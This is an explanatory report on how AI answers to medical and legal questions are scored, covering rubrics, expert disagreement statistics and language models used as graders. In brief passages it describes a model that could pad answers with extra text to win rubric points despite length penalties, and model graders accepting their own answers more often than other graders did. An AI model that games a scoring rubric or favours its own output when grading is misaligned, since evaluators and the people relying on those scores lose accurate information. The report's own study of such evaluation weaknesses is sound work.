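On the original test, GPT-5.5 has the highest of these three scores before the adjustment and the lowest after it. Its answers were about 550 characters longer than those of the other two models. The fixed penalty lowers a score as much for an important warning as for a polite closing sentence of the same length, so whether the last-place ranking is fair depends on what the extra text said.

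Scores also differ widely between skills, which the averages don't show. *InclusionMed* reports HealthBench Professional results by skill. The ten models with the best overall results across five tests had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. For safety and ethics, scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The criteria for calculations may be stricter, so the medians are weak evidence that models are worse at calculations than at communicating with patients. Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative, because both are scored against the same criteria.

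GPT-6 Astra came first among these ten models in all six medical specialties on HealthBench Professional, but fourth in the overall ranking. It may be especially good at answering clinicians' questions. But OpenAI made both the model and the test, so the circularity that worried a reviewer of the Nature Medicine study could also affect this result.

### Giving no credit below a threshold

An average can make a model look better than it is if many of its answers contain a few correct points and leave out most of what matters. Zheng and colleagues designed ClinConsensus, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, to deal with this. Each case has 30 criteria worth one point each, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. If it meets s criteria, its score is

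max(0, s − 9)/21

| Criteria met | Share of criteria | ClinConsensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met an average of 39.6 to 52.1 per cent of the criteria, but their ClinConsensus scores were 17.8 to 32.9 per cent.

The threshold comes from physicians' answers to 285 of the cases, which a separate group of physicians marked. The answers met an average of 10.19 criteria, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the answers would have scored 0.

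These results don't show that the models are better doctors. Physicians graded the physicians' answers, while GPT-5.1 graded the models'. The physicians may also have written short answers that left out things they would routinely do, in which case the rubric partly measures how much somebody writes down. But the test is harder for models than a random set of cases would be, because Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which three earlier models had scored above 50 per cent.

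The formula can also give the less consistent of two models a higher average. Suppose one model meets ten criteria in each of two cases, and another meets 18 in one case and two in the other. Both meet a third of the criteria overall. The first model's ClinConsensus score is 5 per cent and the second's is 21 per cent, although only the first reached the threshold in both cases. A hospital that wants reliable answers would do better to count how many answers fall below the threshold.

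An answer can reach the threshold and still be unsafe, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. All 30 criteria have the same weight and unsafe advice carries no penalty, so an answer that meets 20 of them gets the same score even if it misses the one about a dangerous drug interaction.

### Legal rubrics

Legal rubrics can give credit for asking the right questions. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has about 12,500 criteria for 850 questions on Chinese law. Some of the questions imitate clients who are vague or upset, or who leave out facts that hurt their case. A client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts don't amount to criminal fraud. The criteria for these questions list the missing facts that would decide the case, and a model earns points by asking about them. A reference answer is poorly suited to such questions because nobody can write the final advice before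 the client replies.

Shi and colleagues also show how a rubric can change the mark for a single answer. The question concerned a couple who had divorced on paper so that they could buy a home and keep their public rental housing. They kept living together and later disagreed about how to divide lottery winnings. A model grader without a rubric gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80, but the same answer got 49 with the rubric. It received full marks for its conclusion, but only 24 out of 30 for analysis, 10 out of 20 for the facts and 5 out of 20 for statutes.

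The answer didn't explain why the couple had divorced, and it omitted one of the Civil Code articles that the rubric required. A lawyer who has to defend the conclusion in court would want to know about both gaps. A client who only wants to know how to split the money might consider 76.5 the more accurate score. Shi and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the benefit of rubrics, so the typical difference may be smaller. None of the ten models they tested did well overall, and a later version of *PLAWBENCH* reports the same for 27 models.

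LexRubric has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. About two-thirds of the criteria concern legal accuracy or reasoning. Chen and colleagues had three experts work on each question and then combined their criteria into one rubric. The experts' fees were about $154,000 for the original 872 questions, or $177 per question. That is a lot for a single comparison, but researchers can reuse the test on later models without paying experts again.

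Chen and colleagues then tested the rubrics on three Qwen models of different sizes. When the larger models didn't score higher, as expected, the team looked for faults in the rubric and discarded questions it couldn't repair. This probably removed many vague criteria. It may also have removed some good questions on which a larger model gives worse advice, which would make LexRubric's ranking follow model size more consistently than it should.

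Writing rubrics by hand is too slow for very large collections, but court judgments already contain some of the necessary material. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) turned 24,000 judgments into LEGIT, a collection of trees that show each side's arguments and the court's conclusions. In the stained carpet case, the main question would be whether the landlord must return the deposit. One branch might hold the arguments about ordinary wear, and another those about the deadline.

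Lee and colleagues use these trees to measure both how many of the issues a model covers and how many it gets right. In their experiments, training models with the rubrics as a reward made their reasoning more correct, but the models covered fewer issues. Letting models look up legal sources improved their reasoning overall. Because the trees come from what the parties argued, a model would presumably get no credit for a strong argument that neither lawyer thought of.

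A test of how well AI systems help people with civil legal problems shows why scores for separate skills are useful. The testing company Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published the results in November 2026, and EconoTimes reported them in *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*. Legal aid experts helped develop the scenarios, which involve the law of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the 23 AI systems tested could search the web and ask questions before they answered.

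| | Result |
|---|---|
| Criteria met when explaining the law | 78–87% |
| Criteria met when naming a specific local service | 30–50% |
| Highest overall score (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 76% |
| Score that Vals AI requires of a dependable first contact | 80% |

Most of the systems usually included a national directory of legal services, which leaves the tenant to work out which listed organisation covers the right area. A developer who saw only an overall score of 76 per cent would miss this problem and might try to improve the legal explanations, which are already good. The test also can't show whether anyone would have got a lawyer or kept their home.

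### Rubrics and direct comparisons

Scoring answers with a rubric takes longer than choosing between two answers, and it can be worse at identifying the better one. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 lawyers. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and a data company recruited the other 40. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting a client email and preparing questions for jurors.

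Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of each piece of work, so that the order of quality would be known. The instructions varied qualities such as depth, precision and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
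|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Intended better version ahead, single judgements | 54% | 67% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer, because Yang and colleagues calculated them after combining the judgements of about 17 lawyers on each task. Combining judgements turns a modest but consistent advantage into an almost perfect ranking. Individual lawyers chose the version intended to be worse in a third of the comparisons.

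The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria rarely separated the versions. When Yang and colleagues compared two versions' points on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to mention a deadline, an answer that only states the date gets the same point as one that also explains what happens if the client misses it. The rubrics had not been designed to measure the qualities that the instructions varied, so other rubrics might have done better.

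Length explains much of the success of the comparisons. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the version intended to be worse was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66 per cent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better versions. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing the effect of length would reduce the 67 per cent in the table to about 56, hardly better than the rubrics' 54. But this adjustment probably removes too much, because a legal analysis that covers more exceptions has to be longer.

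Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics, because a list of unmet criteria can show a law firm what to fix. They suggest that lawyers could use a rubric as a checklist while comparing two answers, which would let them also consider merits it doesn't cover.

### A reference answer in pieces

To some extent, a rubric is just a reference answer split into parts. The LexRubric experts worked from reference answers, and the trees in LEGIT are the court's own analysis in another form.

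Splitting the reference answer into criteria solves several problems. Suppose the rubric for the question about a child's fever gives 10 points for advising against aspirin, 5 for suggesting paracetamol and −10 for telling the parent to give aspirin. The dangerous answer, which had a perfect ROUGE-1 score, now gets −10/15, or −0.67. The sound answer, which had a ROUGE-1 of 0.09, gets 15/15. The grader looks for the advice, so "acetaminophen" is as good as "paracetamol", and leaving out "not" affects the score more than leaving out "the".

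Experts can also use points to show how serious each error is. In Gumus's rubrics, an answer gains 5 points for correctly reporting the direction and size of a treatment's effect, and loses 6 if it cites a source that doesn't exist or that the system never retrieved. Another criterion requires the wording to fit the strength of the evidence, so an answer must use "may" or "might" if the evidence is weak. The four systems Gumus tested failed this criterion in 19 to 33 per cent of their attempts, usually because they sounded too certain. The difference in wording could matter to a patient deciding whether to have an operation. However, Gumus wrote these criteria alone, and physicians had not finished reviewing them when the results came out.

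A rubric still depends on what its writers thought of. If the lawyer who wrote the rubric for the stained carpet considered only ordinary wear, an answer about the landlord's missed deadline may score close to 0. Writers can prevent this by accepting alternatives, as the Thomson Reuters experts did when they added "or another relevant case" to a criterion. Having several experts write criteria independently also helps, though physicians don't always agree even on whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion.

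Errors that the rubric doesn't list are more worrying. An answer to the warfarin question could warn against ibuprofen, recommend paracetamol with the right dose limit, ask about the injury and then suggest a muscle rub containing methyl salicylate. This ingredient is related to aspirin, passes through the skin and can increase the effect of warfarin. The rubric has no criterion for muscle rubs, so the answer would still score 18/18. A physician who read it without a rubric might well notice the problem. Experts can add a general criterion such as "recommends anything that raises the risk of bleeding", but applying it requires knowing which products do.

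The reward for length is also hard to remove. Under the warfarin rubric, asking about the injury is worth 3/18, or nearly 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. At HealthBench Professional's penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, a model could add more than 5,000 characters, or several hundred words, to meet that one criterion and still raise its score, even though most patients with a sore back would prefer the shorter answer.

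## How often experts disagree and what that does to a score

Rubrics, error audits and blind comparisons all rely on expert judgement, as do the studies that compare similarity scores with experts' ratings. But experts often disagree. If one physician thinks an answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the answer's score depends on who marks it. In the warfarin rubric, the score would be either 0.39 or 0.83, depending on whether the physician marking it thinks the daily limit is too high.

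### Two physicians, one answer

The most detailed evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test with physician-written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and recorded whether the answer met it. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion, 94 per cent of which were judged by exactly two physicians.

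Agreement in the other 77.5 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because 77 per cent of all the judgements were "met". Two people marking at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6 per cent of cases. If every case had two raters, Cohen's kappa would be approximately

(0.775 − 0.6458)/(1 − 0.6458) = 0.365

In 100 typical cases, both physicians would mark the criterion as met in about 66 and as not met in about 12, and they would disagree on the rest. So if one physician says an answer fails a criterion, a second agrees only about half the time.

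The same judgements can also produce quite different scores, depending on how an evaluator combines them.

| Rule for counting a criterion as met | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Both physicians must say so | 66% |
| One physician, chosen at random, decides | 77% |
| Either physician is enough | 88% |

The rule for combining experts' ratings matters little if an evaluator applies the same one to every model and only wants a ranking, but it matters more for published rates of harm. NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, so a majority rule would probably give higher rates.

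### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in the physicians' marks into parts. The criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4 per cent, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in physicians' judgements of particular cases. That overstates the noise, because the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. A kappa of 0.365 implies that two physicians marking the same case share roughly 36 per cent of the variance. The criterion explains 16 points of that, which leaves about 21 for real differences between answers. About 61 points of the total variance are disagreement that consistent differences in strictness can't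 explain.

Replacing a few unusual physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty was clearly worse than the others either, as none of 300 comparisons between specialties showed a significant difference.

Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. They split in 38.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quality group, where fewer than half of the judgements were "met", and in 1.9 per cent of cases where more than 94 per cent were. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because physicians can't disagree much about an answer that nearly all of them pass. The effect remained in an analysis that reduced this problem, but quality explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

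Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing as when there was no uncertainty, but 1.01 times as high when only the medical knowledge was uncertain. Physicians who know that the research is inconclusive can still agree that an answer should say so. But if a patient on warfarin asks about back pain without saying whether they fell, one physician may accept a sensible recommendation while another insists that the answer ask about a fall first.

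The labels still explain only 3.4 per cent of the variation, so most disagreement has some other cause. Some of it may arise because individual physicians judge inconsistently. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies. For one borderline diagnosis, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 per cent of the time.

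### A ten-item tool for clinicians

Experts can disagree in more ways when they use a scale with several points. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for rating ten qualities of AI output, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. Raters score each quality on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

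Fifteen clinicians tried the tool on 250 items, which included answers to health questions from Reddit, health images and videos, and letters between doctors. Three or four clinicians rated each item, producing 9,600 ratings. Two clinicians chose the same response 30.8 to 53.4 per cent of the time, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, agreement rose to between 59.3 and 79.6 per cent.

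Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the variation was in the strength of the ratings, not their direction. That seems right, though raters are also more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. All fifteen clinicians were investigators in the study, so other clinicians might agree less. The tool asks clinicians to imagine an expert's answer before rating the actual answer, and eight of the fifteen were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this.

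Experts may agree more on a total score than on the individual items, because their disagreements on those items can cancel out when the scores are added. Deschepper (2026) reports high agreement on the overall score for AI-written clinical letters but lower agreement on individual items.

### Lawyers marking the same answer

Law examiners regularly mark essays, but their marks also vary widely. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Clemens Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on Germany's scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42 per cent of marks were within a point of the exam's average. The 6.47-point gap is between the most extreme of 23 marks, so two graders picked at random would differ by less, about two points if the marks roughly follow a bell curve.

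Three legal experts rated 50 answers for *LEXam* (2025), a set of Swiss law exam questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings differed by 1.95 points, with an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49. Differences in how strictly the experts graded may explain part of this gap, because they lower kappa but not correlation.

Agreement also depends on what the lawyers have to judge. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed lawyers gave separate marks for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis in models' answers to 87 bar exam questions. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74. In *JUDGEBERT*, five annotators judged whether a simplified sentence keeps the legal meaning of the original. Their alpha was only 0.10, and two of them regularly disagreed with the other three.

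A detailed marking scheme can help graders agree. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2026), 14 graders marked the same 16 German public law exams. Six had only an outline of the solution, while eight also had a scheme that assigned points to each part. The paper concludes that the scheme made marking more objective. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.91 between the course instructor and the graders who had the scheme. The researchers had picked exams from across the range of grades, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

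Official marking rules don't cover everything, so examiners who share them can still disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners marked 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, five for each of three questions. They had written the questions and reference answers, and all used the same official marking rules. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 overall, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71. On two of the questions it was 0.75. On the third, about a company director's authority, it was −0.34, which is worse than chance.

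Most of the disagreement was over three answers that each reached the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith.

| Marks out of 10 | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Answer 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The rules don't specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing. A pass requires roughly half marks, so answers without that citation would fail with Examiner A and pass with the other two. On the other 12 answers, the examiners' agreement (alpha) was 0.73.

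### When nearly every answer gets a high mark

*LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect agreement between two annotators, a final-year law student and a research assistant with a PhD in law. They rated 100 legal propositions (short statements of what the law is) that language models wrote based on decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Their agreement was 0.96 on a statistic called Gwet's AC1, though the paper later gives 0.94.

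The annotators judged 95 of the 100 propositions valid, and the average rating for faithfulness to the source was 2.95 out of 3. Xu and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be very low when most ratings are the same. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, as 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of ratings in one of two categories. The HealthBench figures give an AC1 of 0.65, compared with a kappa of 0.365.

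AC1 can be high even when reviewers disagree about rare failures. The two hypothetical reviewers each flagged 5 answers in 100 as dangerous but agreed on only one, which gives a kappa of about 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.91. Something similar may have happened in *LP-Eval*, where all five invalid propositions failed because they did not state a legal norm. That requirement was also a significant source of disagreement between the annotators.

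A related statistic, AC2, gives partial credit for ratings that are close. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators rate models' summaries of court judgments. Their AC2 was at least 0.93 for every quality they rated, although for one quality they chose the same rating only 64 per cent of the time. The ten-item clinical tool had an AC2 between 0.49 and 0.80. Comparing that range with the figures for court summaries would understate the tool's agreement, while comparing it with a kappa would overstate it.

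### Noise or information

Many evaluators treat disagreement as noise. On this view, an answer has a true quality that each expert measures with some error, and the remedy is more raters. If one rater's marks have reliability r, the average of k raters' marks has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With HealthBench's 0.365 as r, the average of three physicians' ratings would have a reliability of 0.63, and the average of five would have 0.74. Reaching 0.80 would take seven physicians. Having that many grade every answer is expensive, but evaluators could start with two and add more only when those two disagree.

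Others treat disagreement as information about the question. The average mark for the first Thai answer in the table is 5.3, which corresponds to "acceptable" reasoning in the official rules, but one examiner considered the reasoning unusable and the others considered it good. Adding ten examiners would show how common each view is, but it wouldn't settle how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. Nagl and colleagues therefore treat the marks for an exam solution as a distribution of plausible judgements.

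An evaluator can tell noise from a real dispute by having the same experts mark the same answers again some weeks later. Averaging makes sense if the experts often change their marks, but if they keep them, the question is one on which competent people disagree.

Adjudication, in which the experts discuss a case or another expert decides it, works well when somebody has simply made a mistake. The oncologist who gave full marks to a summary with the cancer in the wrong lung would presumably correct the mark. Adjudication can also fill a gap in the rules. The Thai examiners could agree on a deduction for omitting a decisive section and apply it to every later answer. But if the dataset includes only the final mark, its users can't see that an expert disagreed.

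The HealthBench results also suggest writing more complete cases, for example by stating the patient's age, other illnesses and medicines. But a complete case can't test whether a model asks for missing information. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate in HealthBench, at 30 per cent. For these criteria, it would be better to leave the information out and specify whether a good answer must ask a question first or may give advice for each possibility.

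If experts still disagree, evaluators should report the spread of their ratings. A clinic choosing a chatbot would want to know that one physician in three considered an answer unsafe, even if its average rating was high.

### Why this doesn't rescue similarity scores

Disagreement among experts is not by itself a reason to prefer similarity scores. ROUGE always gives the same answer the same score, as would a count of the answer's letters, but repeatability is useful only if the score measures something worth knowing.

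Noisy ratings lower a score's correlation with them, even if the score is good. The highest expected correlation for a perfect score is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For one HealthBench physician's marks, that limit would be about 0.60, so noise can matter a lot. In the rare-disease study, however, the physicians agreed so closely that the limit is about 0.92, so noise explains little of why ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.33.

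Similarity scores don't resolve disputes between experts either. The three Thai examiners all had the same reference answer and still gave marks up to seven points apart. The missing section number would lower a ROUGE score slightly, but ROUGE doesn't measure whether the argument works without it.

Similarity doesn't help to find the disputed cases. Borgohain and Mariathas measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the criterion. Given one case on which physicians disagreed and one on which they agreed, using this measure to pick out the disputed one would succeed 48.8 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Physicians may disagree about whether to ask how a back injury happened, but they would hardly disagree that a child with a fever shouldn't be given aspirin. The advice to give it still earned a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

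## Language models as graders in place of experts

Averaging several experts' grades makes scores more reliable, but experts' time is scarce. Model graders are far quicker and cheaper. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) collected 129,770 grades from five models in just under 24 hours, for about $237. At one minute per grade, an expert working 40 hours a week would need about a year to give that many.

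*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model graders, most often OpenAI models. Studies that compared the graders with people often reported moderate to strong agreement, but the level of agreement varied widely between tasks.

### What a grader has to go on

A grader always receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and it may also receive a reference answer or a rubric. When it grades a reply to the patient on warfarin with a sore back, either one lets it check the reply against an expert's advice. Without them, it has to rely on what it learned in training about ibuprofen and warfarin, and it may pass a dangerous reply if it learned too little. A reference answer or rubric reduces that risk, but a grader that follows one closely will also repeat any mistakes in it.

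Some evaluators let the grader look up clinical guidelines or drug references. Others use a panel of graders and take the average, the median or a majority vote. A panel helps if its members make different mistakes, but voting won't correct a falsehood about a drug that they all learned.

Graders also have biases unrelated to medicine or law. Li and colleagues list preferences for the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Simple precautions help with some of these. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, have a grader choose between two answers to a clinical case and show it each pair in both orders. They record a tie if its choice changes with the order.

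### Graders that come close to experts

Model graders usually agree with experts more closely than similarity scores do, as in MORQA and on the contract questions used to test LeMAJ. Agreeing with experts as closely as experts agree with one another is a harder test.

The panel of language models that grades answers in *MedHELM* (2025), a broad collection of medical tests, seems to agree with clinicians at least as well as clinicians agree with each other. Twenty clinicians scored models' clinical notes and answers to patients' questions, with at least two clinicians scoring each item. The panel's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, while the average correlation between two clinicians was 0.43.

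This small advantage is partly due to how the figures were calculated. The 0.47 compares the panel's average mark with the clinicians' average mark, and averages are steadier than the individual marks behind the 0.43. The researchers also rescaled each rater's marks, so the figures don't reflect differences in strictness. Both figures are low, even though they describe the reliability of two sets of marks averaged together. They correspond to correlations of only about 0.31 between the panel and the clinicians and 0.27 between two clinicians. The panel was about as good as another clinician, but clinicians agreed rather little on this task.

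Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their collection, MedQADE, has 3,800 German medical questions with five model answers each. Ten physicians and nine model graders all marked the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority view with a kappa of 0.694.

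Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of only 0.612, but a fair baseline for the grader must also use a majority view. Philipp and colleagues therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709, slightly higher than the grader's.

The German questions come from flashcards with a missing word or phrase, so the answers are much shorter than most medical advice. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested their grader on 576 pairs of fuller answers for which the clinicians had unanimously preferred one answer or called the two equal. Its kappa with the clinicians was 0.583, or 0.715 without the ties. Leaving out pairs on which clinicians disagreed makes this test easier than ordinary grading.

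On safety alone, the grader's kappa with the clinicians was only 0.311, almost the same as the 0.306 between clinicians. The grader was no worse than a clinician, but agreement this low means neither is a dependable guide to which answer is safer.

### Different tasks and languages

A grader that works well on one task can fail on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares eight graders with physicians on five clinical tasks. No grader matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians' scores 82 per cent of the time on one set of cases and no more than 30 per cent on another. Exact agreement is harder to reach on a finer scale, but the results were similarly uneven on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores.

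*MedKIT* (2026) shows a similar drop between structured and open-ended answers. The Spearman correlation between two clinicians' marks was 0.76 on a structured task and 0.62 on an open-ended one. The correlation between the clinicians' average mark and the marks given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, fell much further, from 0.84 to 0.42.

Results also vary between languages. *HealMed* (2026) contains medical questions in nine languages, and a model grader scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and safety. Medical experts scored 45 of the same answers in each of three languages. The concordance coefficient in the table is 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical, so it is lower if the model is stricter or more lenient than the experts.

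| | Thai | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance with experts | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Scores within one point | 96% | 89% | 64% |
| Experts' average score | 3.84 | 4.36 | 4.68 |
| Grader's average score | 3.85 | 3.92 | 3.93 |

The grader's average was nearly the same in all three languages, while the experts' averages differed by 0.84 points. The grader may have undervalued good Japanese answers, or the Japanese experts may have been lenient. The Japanese experts gave close to full marks on average, which also left little variation for the grader to match. An evaluator would need experts who can mark in more than one language to tell which explanation is right.

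*HealMed* reports its largest drops in Swahili and Zulu. The grader scored 47 per cent of the Swahili answers and 60 per cent of the Zulu ones below 3, compared with 10 per cent in English, but no experts checked its scores in either language. The models also did worse in both languages on multiple-choice questions, which need no grader, so they probably are weaker in Swahili and Zulu, but it is uncertain how much worse their open-ended answers are.

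### What a Polish grader missed

A kappa may not show which kinds of mistakes a grader makes. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the answers. Its kappa with medical experts was 0.649 on 743 answers. The experts accepted 220 answers and the model accepted 270. These totals and the kappa imply roughly the following results.

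| | Grader accepted | Grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted | 187 | 33 |
| Experts rejected | 83 | 440 |

The experts judged that about three in ten of the answers the grader accepted were wrong. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The grader tended to rely on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. Similarity scores have much the same weakness. The experts also objected to misused or non-existent medical terms, such as hybrids of Polish and English.

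Some disagreements came from questions that had a second valid interpretation once the original answer options were removed. An answer could be right under that interpretation but not match the reference.

The experts agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.921) far more than they agreed with the grader. That figure is probably too high as a human baseline, because it comes from a small set of control questions and leaves out one expert whose marks differed from the others'.

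### Marking their own answers

If a model has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error in an answer and then mark that answer correct. The *Nature Medicine* reviewer who objected to one OpenAI model grading another had a related concern.

Philipp and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers, using all 3,800 German questions. For each answer, they compared the mark from the model that wrote it with the average mark from graders in other model families. Four of five models accepted their own answers more often than the other graders did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often. Graders also favoured answers from related models in five of six comparisons.

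These differences don't prove that a grader favours its own answers, because a grader that is lenient towards every model would produce them too. A better measure would subtract the grader's leniency towards unrelated models. The five models were also small or inexpensive. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* reports no systematic self-preference in three stronger graders, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on the four tasks where it tested for this.

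Graders and physicians in the German study also differed in how often they declined to mark an answer, which both could do if they lacked the expertise. The median physician declined to mark 2.7 per cent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 per cent of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders declined at most 0.5 per cent of answers overall, and two of the best, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, marked all 19,000.

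An evaluator therefore can't easily tell which marks a physician should check. One remedy is to have several graders mark each answer and send a physician the answers on which they disagree. This won't catch answers that all the graders misjudge in the same way.

### Agreement among graders

Graders may disagree because a rubric is unclear. Han and Kim tested whether fixing the rubric would help. They had five graders apply each rubric, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts on which the graders disagreed most, without using any human ratings. The table reports agreement with people as a Kendall correlation for the news summaries and as a macro F1 for HealthBench.

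| | Agreement among graders (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, original rubric | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| News summaries, clarified rubric | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| HealthBench, original criteria | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| HealthBench, clarified criteria | 0.36 | 0.66 |

On news summaries, clarifying the disputed parts made the graders agree more with one another but not detectably more with experts. Rewriting the same number of other parts barely changed the graders' agreement, so the gain came from the clarification. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement changed significantly. Han and Kim had rewritten only 5 of its 34 types of criteria, and those 5 applied to 15 per cent of the items, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

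Graders can agree with each other without agreeing with experts. Suppose a rubric asks for "complete" advice about a painkiller, and an editor changes this to "gives the dose and the daily limit". Graders can now apply it consistently. But if the physicians who rated the answers thought that complete advice must include a warning about other medicines, the new wording makes the graders consistently wrong. Han and Kim suggest using graders' disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

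Graders can also agree because they make the same simple mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if an answer asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave the graders an invented answer consisting entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong mark without an explanation.

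### Grading German law exams

Graders of law exams have to assess much longer answers. For *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer and colleagues had 27 models grade students' solutions to two German cases. Sixteen students had written about a public law case in a five-hour mock exam, and 71 had worked on a criminal law case at home over several months, producing solutions about four times as long.

GPT-5 came closest to the human grades. Its weighted kappa depended heavily on what it received besides the case and the student's solution.

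| | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a sample solution | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The rubric helped more than the sample solution, probably because it shows how many points each part is worth. A sample solution shows a perfect answer, but not how much to deduct for a missing step.

With both the rubric and the sample solution, GPT-5 agreed with the public law instructor as well as human graders did, though on only 16 solutions. The criminal law case has no human baseline, so the 0.60 there may mean that the model grades poorly or that examiners would also disagree on this case. Evaluators also cannot assume that a newer version of a model will grade as well. In public law, GPT-5.1 reached only 0.36 with both the rubric and the sample solution, but 0.60 with neither.

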